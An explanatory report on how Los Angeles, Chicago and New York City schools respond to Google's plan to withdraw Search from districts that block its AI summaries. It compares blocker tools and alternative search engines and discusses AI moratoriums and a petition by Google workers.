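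Blocking that address doesn't block AI Overviews, which appear on the ordinary results page, so students with AI Mode blocked can still read the summaries, as students in Los Angeles could until mid-November. The rule may also miss some AI Mode conversations. On mobile devices, Google lets users ask a follow-up question from within a summary, and if the conversation opens without the usual address, the filter won't catch it. Broadcom warns that the rule may stop working if Google changes the code.

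A careful district would probably combine the methods, using one tool to hide summaries and another to block AI Mode. Students could still reach both on a phone, because an extension works only in browsers where the district has installed it and a network filter works only on traffic that passes through it.

### The companies selling blockers

Software companies are "vying" to give districts a workaround, according to Altavena. The products differ more than their advertising suggests, so a district that wants to remove AI Overviews would need to check that a product actually removes them.

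Securly says its filter blocks both AI features. Its chief executive told Rubin that the company had been working on AI filters for about two years. xFanatical says Safe Doc can stop AI results in Google Search, but its instructions only explain how to disable AI Mode, using a setting called "BlockGoogleSearchAIMode". The company recommends controls inside the browser over other approaches. The advice is reasonable, but xFanatical sells this kind of product.

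Gaggle (2026), a student safety company, announced in February that its web filter blocks students' attempts to get around school filters through AI Mode. The filter examines a page as it loads and blocks harmful or inappropriate material. A filter of this kind might still let through an AI-written essay about the Roman Republic, which is neither harmful nor inappropriate in the usual sense.

Customers of Lightspeed Systems, another school filtering company, have been less confident that blocking works. One customer, Fakes, wrote in *Block Google AI Summary*, a request on the company's feedback site, that there was "no reliable way" to block the summaries. Another had resorted to a separate Chrome extension, AI-Free Zone, to disable AI Mode. Lightspeed marked the request as under review. These comments may predate newer products, so they are weak evidence against what companies sell now,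 but they come from people who had to make the software work in schools. Because the companies' claims are meant to sell their products, a district would do well to test a product on its own devices before relying on it.

### Can Google take AI out of Search?

All three blocking methods leave in place the AI that works behind the results, so they can't show whether Google could remove it. But the districts want to remove the written answer and the chatbot, and Google's own documentation undermines its claim on that narrower point.

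Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes AI Overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off, but says they can select the Web filter after a search to see only text links. According to BGR's *The Best Thing About Google's New AI Search Results*, Google launched the filter on 14 May 2024, when AI Overviews were also new. Common Sense Media was still right that families and schools can't turn the AI answers off, because the filter works only if the student chooses to select it. But the page of links comes from Google's own servers without third-party software, so Google can show results without a summary and has done so for more than two years.

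According to the same help page, Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems decide that one would be especially helpful, so some searches already return none. Google also limits the feature to certain countries and languages. For school accounts, Google says in its guidance on age controls that users under 18 get AI Overviews "in some countries and territories", so it already decides partly by location whether a student sees the summaries.

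PPC Land reported that Google extended AI Mode in July 2025 to US accounts on Workspace, its service for organisations, so Search worked on those accounts without AI Mode until quite recently. This is weaker evidence than the Web filter, because Google may have rebuilt parts of Search since then.

The Los Angeles case shows that a very large district can keep using Search without the summaries appearing on students' screens. That is less than TechSpot's headline suggests in saying that the district separated AI from Search "anyway". If the district used a tool that hides summaries, it changed what students see but not Google's product. The case also doesn't show how much it would cost Google to offer an AI-free version. The Web filter is better evidence of that cost, since Google already built and maintains the page.

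Google would still have to build an administrator's setting that applies the links-only view to every search and stops students from switching back. The setting would also have to close off AI Mode and work on phones and tablets as well as Chromebooks. Teachers might also want the knowledge panels back. But Google already offers schools something similar. Its *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains how administrators can force SafeSearch on their users' searches. A setting for AI summaries would be harder to build than a copy of the SafeSearch one, but in both cases the district makes a choice and Google applies it to the results.

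Google has chosen not to give schools a version of Search without AI-written answers, and it may have good reasons. But the evidence does not support its stronger claim that such a version is impossible.

A district that hides the summaries with a blocker has to notice each time the blocker fails, then fix it or wait for a repair. If Google offered its own setting, it could fix a fault for every district at once. Hiding the summaries also doesn't address the Chicago organisers' objections to data sharing and data centres, because Google still processes the student's question and generates an answer. A setting that stopped Google from generating the summary would avoid that computation, but Google would still receive the question.

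### Blockers under the 3 November plan

Google has not said publicly how it will treat districts that use blockers once the plan takes effect. Ortutay and colleagues' report on the Los Angeles block, first published nine days after the summaries disappeared, contains no comment from Google on the block itself.

The plan appears to let a district turn Search on and keep its blocker. The planned switch depends on what the administrator selects, and Google has not announced any check on whether students see the AI. Phillips probably meant schools that leave the switch off when he said that schools banning AI would lose Search, but a district with a moratorium would want confirmation.

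Google could make blockers harder to use. It can see when a search asks for the links-only view because the code for that view is in the address. It could withdraw the code, redesign the page or add restrictions to its terms for schools. There is no evidence that it plans any of this. An ordinary redesign is more likely to break a blocker by accident.

The new switch may also work differently from the existing one. Now, when administrators turn off the Search service for a student, the student can still search. According to Google's instructions, the student can still use some features, including AI Overviews, much as a signed-out user can. Phillips described a message that Search is unavailable, which implies that the new switch is stricter. Districts can't test their blockers against it until Google releases it or explains how it works.

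Los Angeles's one-year moratorium, announced in September 2026, should still be in force in early 2027, when Search goes off for school accounts. The district will probably have to decide during the moratorium whether to keep Search. To keep it, the district will have to turn Search back on and rely on a blocker to keep the AI away from students. Chicago, which was looking for a similar tool, would face the same problem.

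## Chicago: a district weighing a blocker or another search engine

Chicago Public Schools chose to try a blocker first, with another search engine as a fallback. On 3 December 2026 Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that staff would update the web filters that night to block AI summaries in Google Search. They would test the filters over the next week and then use them across the district. Kelleher (2026) reported the plan in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* for Board Rule, a newsletter about the Chicago school board. Wagner's office had also begun to look at other search engines, but he named none.

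### The Gemini rollout that Chicago dropped

The district had planned to give high school students the Gemini chatbot on their Google Classroom accounts in the 2026-27 school year. Teachers learned in the week before classes began on 24 August that the district had scrapped the plan, according to *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (Eng, 2026), a report for the news site Axios.

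The district and the parents who opposed the rollout disagree about what caused the reversal. Illinois Families for Public Schools had begun publicising the plan about two weeks earlier, and on 13 August it gave parents an online tool for writing to the district. The group welcomed the "rapid reversal" and suggested it had played a part. District officials said they had made the decision in May, after the district's AI committees questioned whether schools were ready and teachers in three schools tried the chatbot in an early adopters' programme.

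The district's account is plausible, because a trial and a committee review take longer than the few days between the letter-writing tool and the news. But Eng's only source for the date is the officials, and it is odd that teachers heard nothing for three months. The parents may have hurried the announcement without causing the decision. If the district did decide in May, it wasn't responding to Google's new default, because Google didn't announce until June that Gemini would be available to all students.

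The reversal also did not rule out Gemini's return. A district document that Eng quotes describes a "future-readiness model", under which staff would work with individual schools on possible rollouts. Chicago Public Schools' *Active Generative AI Pilots* still lists Gemini among the products on trial and describes the trial as a step before any decision on district-wide use.

### A block with a gap in it

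By the November protest, the district was blocking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on student accounts. Seminera wrote that it had done so "recently", and CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* presented the block as news, but neither gives a start date. In August, though, the district was abandoning a plan to introduce Gemini to high school students, so it probably restricted that chatbot before the dispute over Search began.

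The district's main concern is safety. In undated guidance on student use, Chicago Public Schools wrote that students had no direct access to generative AI at school because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to build guardrails that met its expectations for student safety and equitable use. The district is also concerned about data. According to a separate Chicago Public Schools page, it blocks unapproved AI products on its network and approves only companies that agree not to store its data or train their models on it. The same page lists Gemini as one of the district's own enterprise products, so the district seems satisfied with Google's data terms. Its objection to giving students the chatbot appears to rest more on how the chatbot behaves.

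The block covers the well-known chatbots but leaves other AI in place. Elementary schools use Amira, an AI reading assistant. Another page of Chicago Public Schools guidance suggests that students do research with Gemini Deep Research, a tool that gathers and summarises sources, but they would find it blocked on their school accounts. Chicago has no binding policy on AI, which helps explain such contradictions. The district has issued guidance to educators since 2024, according to Focal News' *Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum* (2026).

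Focal News describes the AI in Google Search as the one exception to the block on student accounts. This is a large exception, because Search can answer the same homework questions as the blocked chatbots. The article is unsigned and wrongly lists Google Classroom among the services that Google will turn off, but its quotations from the district match Seminera's.

### From a statement to a filter test

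*Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) reports that on 9 November, two days before the protest, district officials said they had not decided how to respond to Google. By the night of the protest, a spokesperson was telling reporters that the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results. The district wanted students to keep Google's search engine without the AI, but would "look to other search solutions" if it could not arrange that.

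TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) turned this into a flat refusal and reported that the district would use a different search engine. But the district's first choice was to stay with Google, and another engine was the fallback. The word "independently" also suggests that the district did not expect Google to remove the summaries and was looking for a way to do it alone.

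Three weeks later, Wagner gave the committee a schedule after Karen Zaccor, a board member who had just won re-election, asked for an update. If the test went as planned, the district could start using the new filters in all its schools around 10 December, several weeks before Google turns Search off for school accounts. Wagner gave no details about the search companies, saying only, "We're already having some conversations with some of the folks out there." Kelleher mentions no price, tender or deadline.

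Wagner's update was about the summaries, so it is unclear whether the new filters will also stop AI Mode. Chicago would have to block both to match its block on chatbots.

Wagner also told the committee that the district was working on an AI policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, and would bring it to the board. There was no word on a moratorium. At the same meeting a parent, Jennifer Toure, asked how the district would be more deliberate about screen time, educational software and AI in the classroom. Macquline King, the district's chief executive, promised in reply to work with "labor partners" on telling parents how much screen time their children have at school, but did not address educational software or AI.

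### The incoming school board

Most of the people who will decide Chicago's longer-term policy did not hear Wagner. On 3 November, the day Google published its plan, Chicago elected all 21 members of its school board for the first time. The new board was due to take office in January 2027, around when Google's change may take effect.

During the campaign, Illinois Families for Public Schools asked candidates to sign a pledge to ban generative AI for three years. By 1 September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed (Koumpilova, 2026, *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?*). At least 11 signatories won seats, Eng reported. That is a bare majority of the board, so the moratorium could pass if they all vote for the same text. Losing one of their votes could defeat it, unless members who did not sign support it.

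The pledge goes well beyond the present block. It covers teachers as well as students, and it would end screen time before third grade, limit it in later grades, stop the collection of biometric data such as children's voice recordings, and require the district to hire a chief privacy officer. Applied strictly, it would affect Amira and several of the AI products Chicago is testing. Google's plan for Search concerns student accounts, so a district that banned AI for teachers would have to find its own way to remove the summaries from staff searches.

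Some candidates and district officials told Koumpilova that the pledge went too far and would take useful tools away from educators. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of the district, argued in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) that technology that helps teachers adapt lessons has a lot to offer students with special needs and those learning English, and said "We shouldn't throw that out." This is a good argument against banning every AI product for three years, but a weaker one for AI Overviews, which appear above search results whether or not a teacher has planned for them.

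Zaccor was working with parent groups on a resolution about generative AI, screen time and privacy, to present to the board in the coming months. The resolution's terms may matter more than the pledge, because the board can amend a resolution and then has to vote on it.

### Three options for a district that bars generative AI

Under Google's plan, a district like Chicago can turn Search on and accept the AI, turn it on and block the AI, or leave it off and send students to another search engine. The table compares these options.

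| | Accept Search with AI | Block the AI in Search | Use another search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on students | Familiar results, with AI answers | Familiar links; AI answers return if the blocker fails | Different results, possibly with that engine's own AI answers |
| Work for staff | Turn on one setting; teach students to check the answers | Install, test and keep repairing the blocker | Review the engine, change the default, help teachers and students adjust |
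| Known cost | No new software | Some extensions are free; Chicago has given no figure | Chicago has given no figure |
| What still depends on Google | Search, Chromebooks, Classroom, Docs and Drive | The same | Chromebooks, Classroom, Docs and Drive |

Accepting the AI is the least work for technical staff, but it shifts some work to the classroom. The AI answers are inaccurate about 10% of the time, according to Eng. At that rate, if 30 seventh graders each looked up a different question about the Roman Republic, about three would get an answer containing an error, and their teacher would not know which three. Amanda Kordeliski, the president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that the summaries can make more work for students, "because then they have to find what's wrong". A teacher could use a bad summary in a lesson on checking sources, but most searches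 happen outside such lessons.

This option also conflicts with Chicago's promises to parents. Chicago Public Schools' *AI General Guidance for All Stakeholders* lets parents keep their child off particular AI tools and requires parental consent for students under 18 to use Gemini. Google's plan has no separate switch for the AI in Search. To honour one family's refusal, a school would therefore have to take Search away from that child or block the AI on the child's account. A school that needs a blocker for one student may as well use it for all of them.

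Blocking changes the least for students. The seventh grader still gets the links that a teacher expects and can use the same search habits at school and at home. The technology office has to maintain the block, but Chicago already runs filters, so it may not need to buy anything. The district is short of money. Kelleher, citing the *Chicago Tribune*, reported on 4 December that teachers and staff were likely to be sent layoff notices that day, after $150 million that the board had counted on from the state did not arrive.

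A school could also teach students to add "-ai" to a search, which Eng says turns off the AI response for that one query. This is free and needs no software, but it can't replace a block, because the students who most want a quick answer would have to choose not to get one.

Moving to another engine takes more preparation, although Google's plan makes one step, blocking Google Search, easier. If a district blocks google.com now, a carelessly written rule can also block Classroom and Docs, because their web addresses end in google.com too. Once the plan takes effect, the district can leave the Search switch off, and Google will close Search to its school accounts. Ross points out that students would keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive.

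Chicago could change its search engine without replacing Google's whole set of school products, which would surely be a major undertaking, as Focal News warned. But the change would do little to make Chicago independent of Google, because students would still open a Chromebook, collect an assignment in Classroom and write it in Docs. Google could add AI to any of these later. Parents who object to Google's place in schools, as the Chicago organisers do, would get only a small part of what they want.

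A blocker is the best first step for Chicago. It fits the district's existing rules and is easy to reverse, and a week of testing will show whether it works on the current version of Google's page. The case for switching to another search engine becomes stronger if the blocker keeps failing or if Google's new terms forbid it.

### The other search engines

Switching to another search engine would solve Chicago's problem only if it keeps AI answers away from students more reliably than a blocker on Google. Most large engines now show AI answers too. The district would need a setting that administrators can lock for every student, because a child can change an ordinary preference and turn AI answers back on in seconds.

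Microsoft's Bing is the largest alternative, and the district already has a relationship with Microsoft. Chicago's guidance lists Copilot, Microsoft's AI chatbot, as an enterprise product but bars students under 18 from using it. Education Week reported in September that Copilot is off by default for school accounts and that administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 or older. Chicago's rule is therefore stricter than Microsoft's, unless the district's table is out of date. Either way, Microsoft treats Copilot much as critics wanted Google to treat Gemini in August.

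Those rules apply to the chatbot, but Bing also puts AI-written answers in its search results. A district that switched to Bing because Copilot was off could still end up with AI summaries, from Microsoft instead of Google. Before signing anything, Chicago would have to ask Microsoft whether an administrator can remove the answers from the results page.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, looks like a better fit. By 2025 it had AI answers too, but users could turn them off in its settings. A school would still need to find out whether it can lock that setting on every Chromebook. Filtering explicit content should be less of an obstacle, since both Bing and DuckDuckGo have long let networks force their strictest setting, but those filters would not remove AI answers.

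Perplexity would not suit a district with Chicago's rules, because its main product is an AI-written answer. The district's guidance lists it as off-limits to children under 13 and as requiring a parent's consent for those aged 13 to 17.

Privacy could take the longest to settle. Chicago reviews educational technology under the Student Online Personal Protection Act, an Illinois law on student data, and lists what it approves in a catalogue. The review would have to establish what data a search company records when a child searches, how long it keeps that data, and whether it uses it for advertising or to train AI. An engine that works without an account may collect less about each student, but it also can't determine a student's age, so the district would have to apply any age limits itself, through the browser or its network.

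Google's change is due in early 2027, so Chicago will have little time for such a review if it first waits to see whether its filters keep working. This winter it could instead try one other search engine in a few schools, as it did with Gemini, and have teachers test their usual assignments on both that engine and Google. This would show how much students lose by leaving Google, which nobody in the dispute has measured yet.

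## New York City and Cambridge: how the other two protest cities responded

New York City's education department asked Google to turn off the AI summaries in students' searches. Zimmer (2026) reported for Chalkbeat, in *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?*, that by 3 December 2026 the city's schools were using workarounds to block Google's AI on student devices and officials were considering other search engines. Pak records the 11 November rally in Cambridge but not how the public schools or the city government responded, so their position on Google's AI features is unclear.

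### The September moratorium

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced New York's moratorium on 2 September, eight days before classes began. It bans software in which students themselves use generative AI, such as chatbots and AI tutors, from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) to eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), this affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment.

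The ban covers the 2026-27 school year. Parents and advocates had asked for two years. When a reporter asked Mamdani why he had chosen one, he said the city would look at the results after a year and then extend or amend the policy (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The Technology in Schools Coalition, an advisory group of students, parents, educators, union partners and others, is due to make its recommendations in April 2027. Google's change will probably take effect before then, so the city may have to decide about Search without the group's advice.

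New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but by May the chancellor at the time, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). That earlier ban was easier to carry out because ChatGPT was a separate website that schools could block without losing anything else.

The moratorium exempts assistive technology that a student with a disability uses under a formal support plan, such as eye-tracking software that lets a child with cerebral palsy type. English learners keep the tools they need to communicate with teachers, and students can still take the required reading and mathematics assessments on computers. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons or translate messages, but not to grade work or decide whether a student moves up a grade.

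The moratorium stops at eighth grade, but *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, NYC Public Schools' own summary, allows high school students to use generative AI only for specific approved purposes: career courses, pilots and lessons about AI itself. ChatGPT, Claude and companion chatbots are off limits in every grade, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a guide from the civic technology group BetaNYC. An AI Overview that appears while a tenth grader is researching a history essay doesn't fit any of the approved purposes, so the city has a reason to remove the summaries for older students too.

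The city also said it would disable the AI in 38 programs schools already used, or stop using those programs. Ailish Brady, Mamdani's senior adviser for education, told reporters that if the AI in a product could not be turned off, the city would take the product "off the board entirely". She didn't say directly whether this included Gemini, but advocates who met officials said they had been told it would be shut off, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

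Brady's rule, applied strictly to Search, would have much the same effect as Google's plan, because a school that refused the AI would lose the search engine. But Brady was answering a question about educational software under contract and may not have been thinking of search engines. The city kept Search when school started, even though Google gave administrators no setting to remove the summaries.

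### The high school pilots, and who pays for them

Up to 50,000 high school students, about 17% of the total, can take part in five AI pilots, with each student limited to one. A school can have at most five participating classes. Mamdani said that none of the programs was a chatbot and that students would use them for no more than 45 minutes a week, under a teacher's direct supervision.

| Pilot | What students do | Expected use per week |
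|---|---|---|
| Quill | Practise close reading and using evidence in English classes | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in mathematics and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes |
| Brisk Teaching | Work through activities based on texts or videos the teacher chose | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Playlab | Use AI applications made for an assignment and check the output for bias | 45 minutes, for two assignments a term |
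| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI solutions to problems in their community | One class period |

The organisers of the New York rally told parents in their call to the protest, Action Network's *Tell Google*, that Google was "the funder behind several of the pilots". The call does not name the pilots or point to any evidence about their funding. Neither City Hall's announcement nor the department's summary names a funder, though the department does explain how it chose the tools, including a review of data privacy and security.

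The claim is therefore unconfirmed. It is also vague, since Google could be paying for the pilots directly or could have given money to an organisation that makes one of the tools. A grant to such an organisation might not give Google any say over what happens in New York's classrooms. The city could settle the question by publishing the contracts and disclosing any outside funding.

Mamdani defended the moratorium partly by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by corporations that stood to profit. The department is developing its own evaluation of the pilots. It would be worth finding out whether Google is paying for the pilots, because if it is, parents could reasonably have the same doubts about the results.

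### What the mayor and the education department did after 3 November

Mamdani responded to Google's plan the day it came out, accusing the company in a post on X of "trying to use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, Gothamist). CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* listed him among Google's critics that afternoon. At the rally eight days later, a member of the moratorium coalition carried a sign with another line from the post, about corporations dictating how the city teaches its children.

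The education department was more restrained. By 6 November its spokesperson, Nicole Brownstein, had said that officials were "reaching out to Google to discuss this update further" and still working out how it would affect schools. She said the city had disabled Gemini and AI Mode on the Chromebooks it issued to students, but that AI Overviews still appeared in their search results. The city had asked Google to disable the summaries. Gould's report does not date the requests, so they may have come before the November plan.

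AI Overviews stayed visible for at least the first eight weeks of the moratorium. A seventh grader in Queens who searched for why the Roman Republic fell could still get an AI-written answer at the top of the page, while the city was telling software companies to remove AI from their reading programs.

The organisers say on their page that both AI Mode and AI Overviews are part of every city student's Google account, which seems to contradict Brownstein. The statements could both be true, because the city was talking about Chromebooks and the organisers about accounts. If the city blocked AI Mode only on the devices, a student who signed in on a family computer might still be able to use it. The block may not cover every school computer either. City officials told Gould that the system had 1.3 million Chromebooks, of which about 500,000 were assigned to students and 800,000 were in schools.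 Brownstein referred to Chromebooks "issued to students", and it is unclear whether that includes the 800,000 in schools.

Google evidently did not agree to the city's request in the following weeks, since on 25 November it still insisted that AI Overviews could not be separated from Search. Rubin, citing *The New York Times* of 18 November, named New York among the large districts considering whether to drop Google's search engine. The workarounds that Zimmer reported on 3 December probably target AI Overviews, because Gemini and AI Mode were already off on student Chromebooks a month earlier.

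New York's response was much the same as that of Los Angeles and Chicago, with a block for now and another search engine as a possibility. It had asked Google first, which was reasonable because a setting from Google could have worked on every device where a student signed in, including home computers. But students still had the summaries while the city waited for an answer.

### What a change of search engine would involve

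State Assembly member Alex Bores, who co-founded an advocacy group for AI regulation, told Gould that Google could let people opt in or out of AI in search, as DuckDuckGo does, or at least offer that choice for children. He said the company was making "an intentional choice not to". If New York considered DuckDuckGo, it would have to check, as Chicago would, that the AI setting could be locked for every student.

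A new search engine would need the city's approval. The department says it must review any tool for data privacy and security before a student can use it. New York State law also requires the department's vendors to sign an agreement about how they handle student information. In September, when principals could buy software again after a freeze of nearly two months, Deputy Chancellor Lindsey Oates warned them that an extra layer of review for smaller purchases would "take some time". The city has little time if it wants an alternative ready for early 2027.

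The Panel for Educational Policy votes on the city's education contracts. After Google's announcement, one of its members, Naveed Hasan, suggested that the city's contracts require technology companies to get permission before changing software the schools had already bought.

If the city's agreement with Google covers Search, a clause of this kind could have required Google to ask before adding AI Mode to students' accounts. But it would not force the company to keep offering an old version of Search forever. Google could still refuse to renew on those terms, and the city would have to decide how much it was prepared to give up. Hasan's idea is probably more useful with smaller suppliers, for whom New York is a major customer.

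In June, well before Google's plan, 29 of the City Council's 51 members wrote to Mayor Mamdani and the chancellor asking them to "immediately pause" generative AI in education, except for teaching about its risks, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Several members praised the September moratorium. The letter helps explain Mamdani's political support for a ban, but it concerned the city's own policy, not Google's later terms for Search.

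### The coalition wants more than Search without AI

The parents who rallied in New York had been campaigning for most of the year. In March the education department published draft guidance on AI, and in April the Coalition for an AI Moratorium, a group of parents, educators and advocates, rallied against it near City Hall. Touré (2026) reported in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* that its members feared for students' privacy, mental health and ability to think critically.

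Hidalgo writes that the March guidance "restricted nothing" and that parents forced the change. "Restricted nothing" is an exaggeration, since the chancellor said in September that the rule against using AI for grading dated from March. The claim about parents is more convincing, because the department moved from draft guidance to a ban in most grades within six months, after a public campaign and a letter from a majority of the council. Mamdani also said that the March draft was meant to start a conversation and that the policy reflected what the city had heard since.

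The coalition's petition sets out its demands. Haimson, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asks the city to do the following:

- stop signing contracts for products or curricula that use AI
- pause the AI that students already use, including AI built into their curricula
- pause AI products that mine students' data

By April, nearly 2,000 people had signed a petition for a two-year moratorium, according to the blog NYC Public School Parents (2026). The blog also cited a letter from more than 200 groups and experts calling for a five-year moratorium.

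Mamdani gave the coalition part of what it wanted in September. Its members called the policy a "step in the right direction" but objected to the pilots, which allow tens of thousands of high school students to use generative AI. The organisers brought up the pilots again in their call to the November rally.

Google could meet the education department's request by offering Search without AI. The coalition would still want a longer moratorium, an end to the pilots and a halt to new AI contracts, none of which Google can grant. Some coalition members also want the schools to use Google less overall. Kelly Clancy, who founded Parents for A.I. Caution and spoke at the rally, told Gould that the dispute was an ideal moment for schools to work out how to "wean" themselves off the company.

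Clancy acknowledged that leaving Google would be hard. All three of her children have to use Google Classroom for homework and remote learning, and she thought Google was counting on the city being unable to leave. But she also saw an opportunity to teach children the fundamentals of research, and suggested spending money on school libraries and books instead of on Google. Better libraries would help students whether or not they kept Google Search, but could not fully replace it, because students also need to find things their school library does not have.

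### The case for keeping AI in New York's schools

New York City officials want to keep some AI in schools, under a policy that depends on the student's age. Mayor Mamdani said it would be irresponsible not to prepare teenagers for a world full of AI. He compared it to a stove, which a sixteen-year-old can learn to use but a six-year-old is too young to use safely. The schools chancellor rejected both the view that schools should adopt AI faster and the view that it has no place in a classroom.

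Others thought the city had gone too far. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity, said a blanket ban through middle school was "not the right call". He said educators were already using AI to produce lessons that parents could use at home and to get faster feedback on students' classwork. The objection has some force, especially for families who can't pay for a tutor. But Buery described the ban as having no exceptions, and it has several. Teachers can also still use AI to prepare lessons, so at least part of what he wanted to protect may be allowed.

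Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the high school programme and wanted students to have more than an hour a week with AI tools. She argued that they would need to understand and question AI before they entered workplaces that relied on it. Her members have an obvious interest in this, but her argument does not depend on that interest. The city accepted a version of the argument when it made lessons about AI compulsory in high school.

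Jean-Claude Brizard, a former chief executive of Chicago's schools, doubted that a ban could work. He told K-12 Dive that banning AI in tools was like asking someone to remove the added sugar from food, because it was everywhere, and that schools should train adults to guide students instead. Google Search illustrates his point, since Google added AI to a product schools were already using. But shops also sell food without added sugar, and the city was asking Google for the equivalent, products without added AI.

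Brizard's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer, because the September policy set out no clear way to enforce the ban. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry it out. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, worried that schools would have to work out "after the fact" whether the products they used were allowed. AI Overviews gave teachers an even harder problem, because the summaries broke the spirit of the ban but appeared in a search engine that the city still allowed.

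## The petition by Google's own workers

On 19 November 2026 more than 500 Google workers publicly asked the company to offer students Search without the AI, much the same request as the one from New York City's education department. Their petition came from the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA, a union for workers at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, that belongs to the larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). None of the three executives who received the petition appears to have replied publicly by early December, and US labour law gives the union no way to make them change the plan.

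### What the workers asked for

The union called the petition "Let Students Search". Young (2026), in *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*, reports that the workers want schools to be able to turn off the AI features in Search and keep the rest. Administrators would then have separate switches for Search and its AI, so a district with a moratorium could turn Search on and the AI off.

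The workers argued that educators should be free to choose how to bring AI into their teaching, which would let schools that want AI use it. They did not ask Google to take Gemini out of schools. Their demand is close to what NPR's reporters understood the protesters to want, and much narrower than what the Chicago organisers wanted.

Adding only the second switch would still leave Search off in any district whose administrator did nothing. The union's president also called on Google to "reverse this decision", which could mean the whole plan, but the specific request concerns only the tie between Search and its AI.

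The union addressed the petition to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet; Elizabeth Hamon Reid, the head of Search; and Chris Phillips, who announced the plan. Phillips runs the education business, but a version of Search without AI would presumably also need work from Reid's engineers, and Pichai is senior to both.

### Who signed

The reported number of signatures grew only slightly after the petition came out. Washenko (2026) covered it on the first day for the technology site Engadget, in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*. Bloomberg later reported more than 540 signatures, according to Young, and the highest reported count is 550. Most of the signatories therefore probably signed before the press covered the petition.

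Bloomberg's count included contractors as well as employees. That fits the union's approach to membership, set out in *Every Google Worker*. The union tries to organise Google's full-time staff, people at Alphabet's other businesses, temporary workers, employees of outside suppliers, and raters, who assess the quality of Google's results and whom Google does not recognise as its contractors. Some signatories may therefore never have seen the code for Search.

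Alphabet has nearly 191,000 employees worldwide, according to Quartz (2026), so 550 signatures would be about 0.3% of them. The share is even lower if that total leaves out contractors. However, the plan concerns American schools, and many of Alphabet's employees work in other countries on unrelated products.

It would be more useful to know how many signatories work on education, but there is no public breakdown by team. The union said Phillips oversees 3,800 employees, though they include the staff of Google's mapping business. If all 550 signatories came from that division, they would make up about 14% of it, which managers would find hard to ignore, but the real figure is probably much lower.

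The union has about 1,400 members, but people outside it also sign its petitions. One that it delivered in July 2026, calling for protection against layoffs, had more than 4,500 signatures. Comparing that with the 550 signatures on the schools petition is a little unfair, because the July petition concerned every employee's own job and the union had been collecting names for months. The workers who objected to the schools plan had only 16 days between Google's announcement and the release of their petition.

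### The three arguments

The workers first argued that the plan is at odds with Google's mission statement, which commits the company to organising information so that everyone can reach it and find it useful. This is a fair argument. Under the plan, some students will lose a tool for finding information because their district objects to a different tool that Google has attached to it.

Google could answer that the mission also includes the word "useful", and that an AI summary makes information more useful to a child who can't get through a long article. It could add that students can still reach the web pages through another search engine. The second answer would be awkward for Google, whose main business is being the best way to reach those pages. The mission argument is strongest for districts that don't object to AI but miss the announcement, because their students would lose Search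 through an oversight. The petition's specific request would not help those students.

The second argument is that teachers should decide how AI enters a classroom. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the union's president, said the decision "belongs to the educators leading it, not the executives" who would profit from wider use of AI. Koul expressed solidarity with teachers' unions, which were also campaigning against the plan. The American Federation of Teachers had its own petition, *Tell Google to stop forcing AI into classrooms*, and Education International's *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) reported the criticism from US unions.

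This argument also rests on principle. But an administrator, rather than an individual teacher, would control the new switch, usually following a policy set by the school board or the mayor. New York's moratorium already overrides any middle school teacher who wants students to use an AI tutor. If teachers made the decision themselves, some would choose AI in districts that now forbid it.

The workers argue that Google should not make this decision for schools, and they have the stronger case. They do not need to settle who within a school system should make it. Google presented its plan as giving schools more control, but a switch for the AI in Search would give them more control than the plan does, and districts that want the AI could keep it.

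The union's third argument is that the plan endangers Google's reputation with school districts, teachers, students and parents, and that lost business would threaten the jobs of the people who serve them. Rob Rose, a software engineer on the Google Education team and a union member, said that lost trust "lands on the workers who build and support these products". Rose is closer to the matter than most signatories, but he gave no figures in the remarks Young quotes.

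Evidence from the districts supports part of this, the loss of trust. Los Angeles, Chicago and New York were all considering other search engines, and Hank Thiele, the Illinois superintendent, thought Google might have badly damaged schools' trust.

The evidence of lost business is weaker, and there is no evidence yet of lost jobs. By early December none of those three districts had announced a switch. New York and Los Angeles together have about 1.4 million students, so losing both would be a small loss compared with the 150 million students and teachers who use Google Classroom worldwide. The districts were also considering changing only their search engine, so they would still need most of what Rose's colleagues build.

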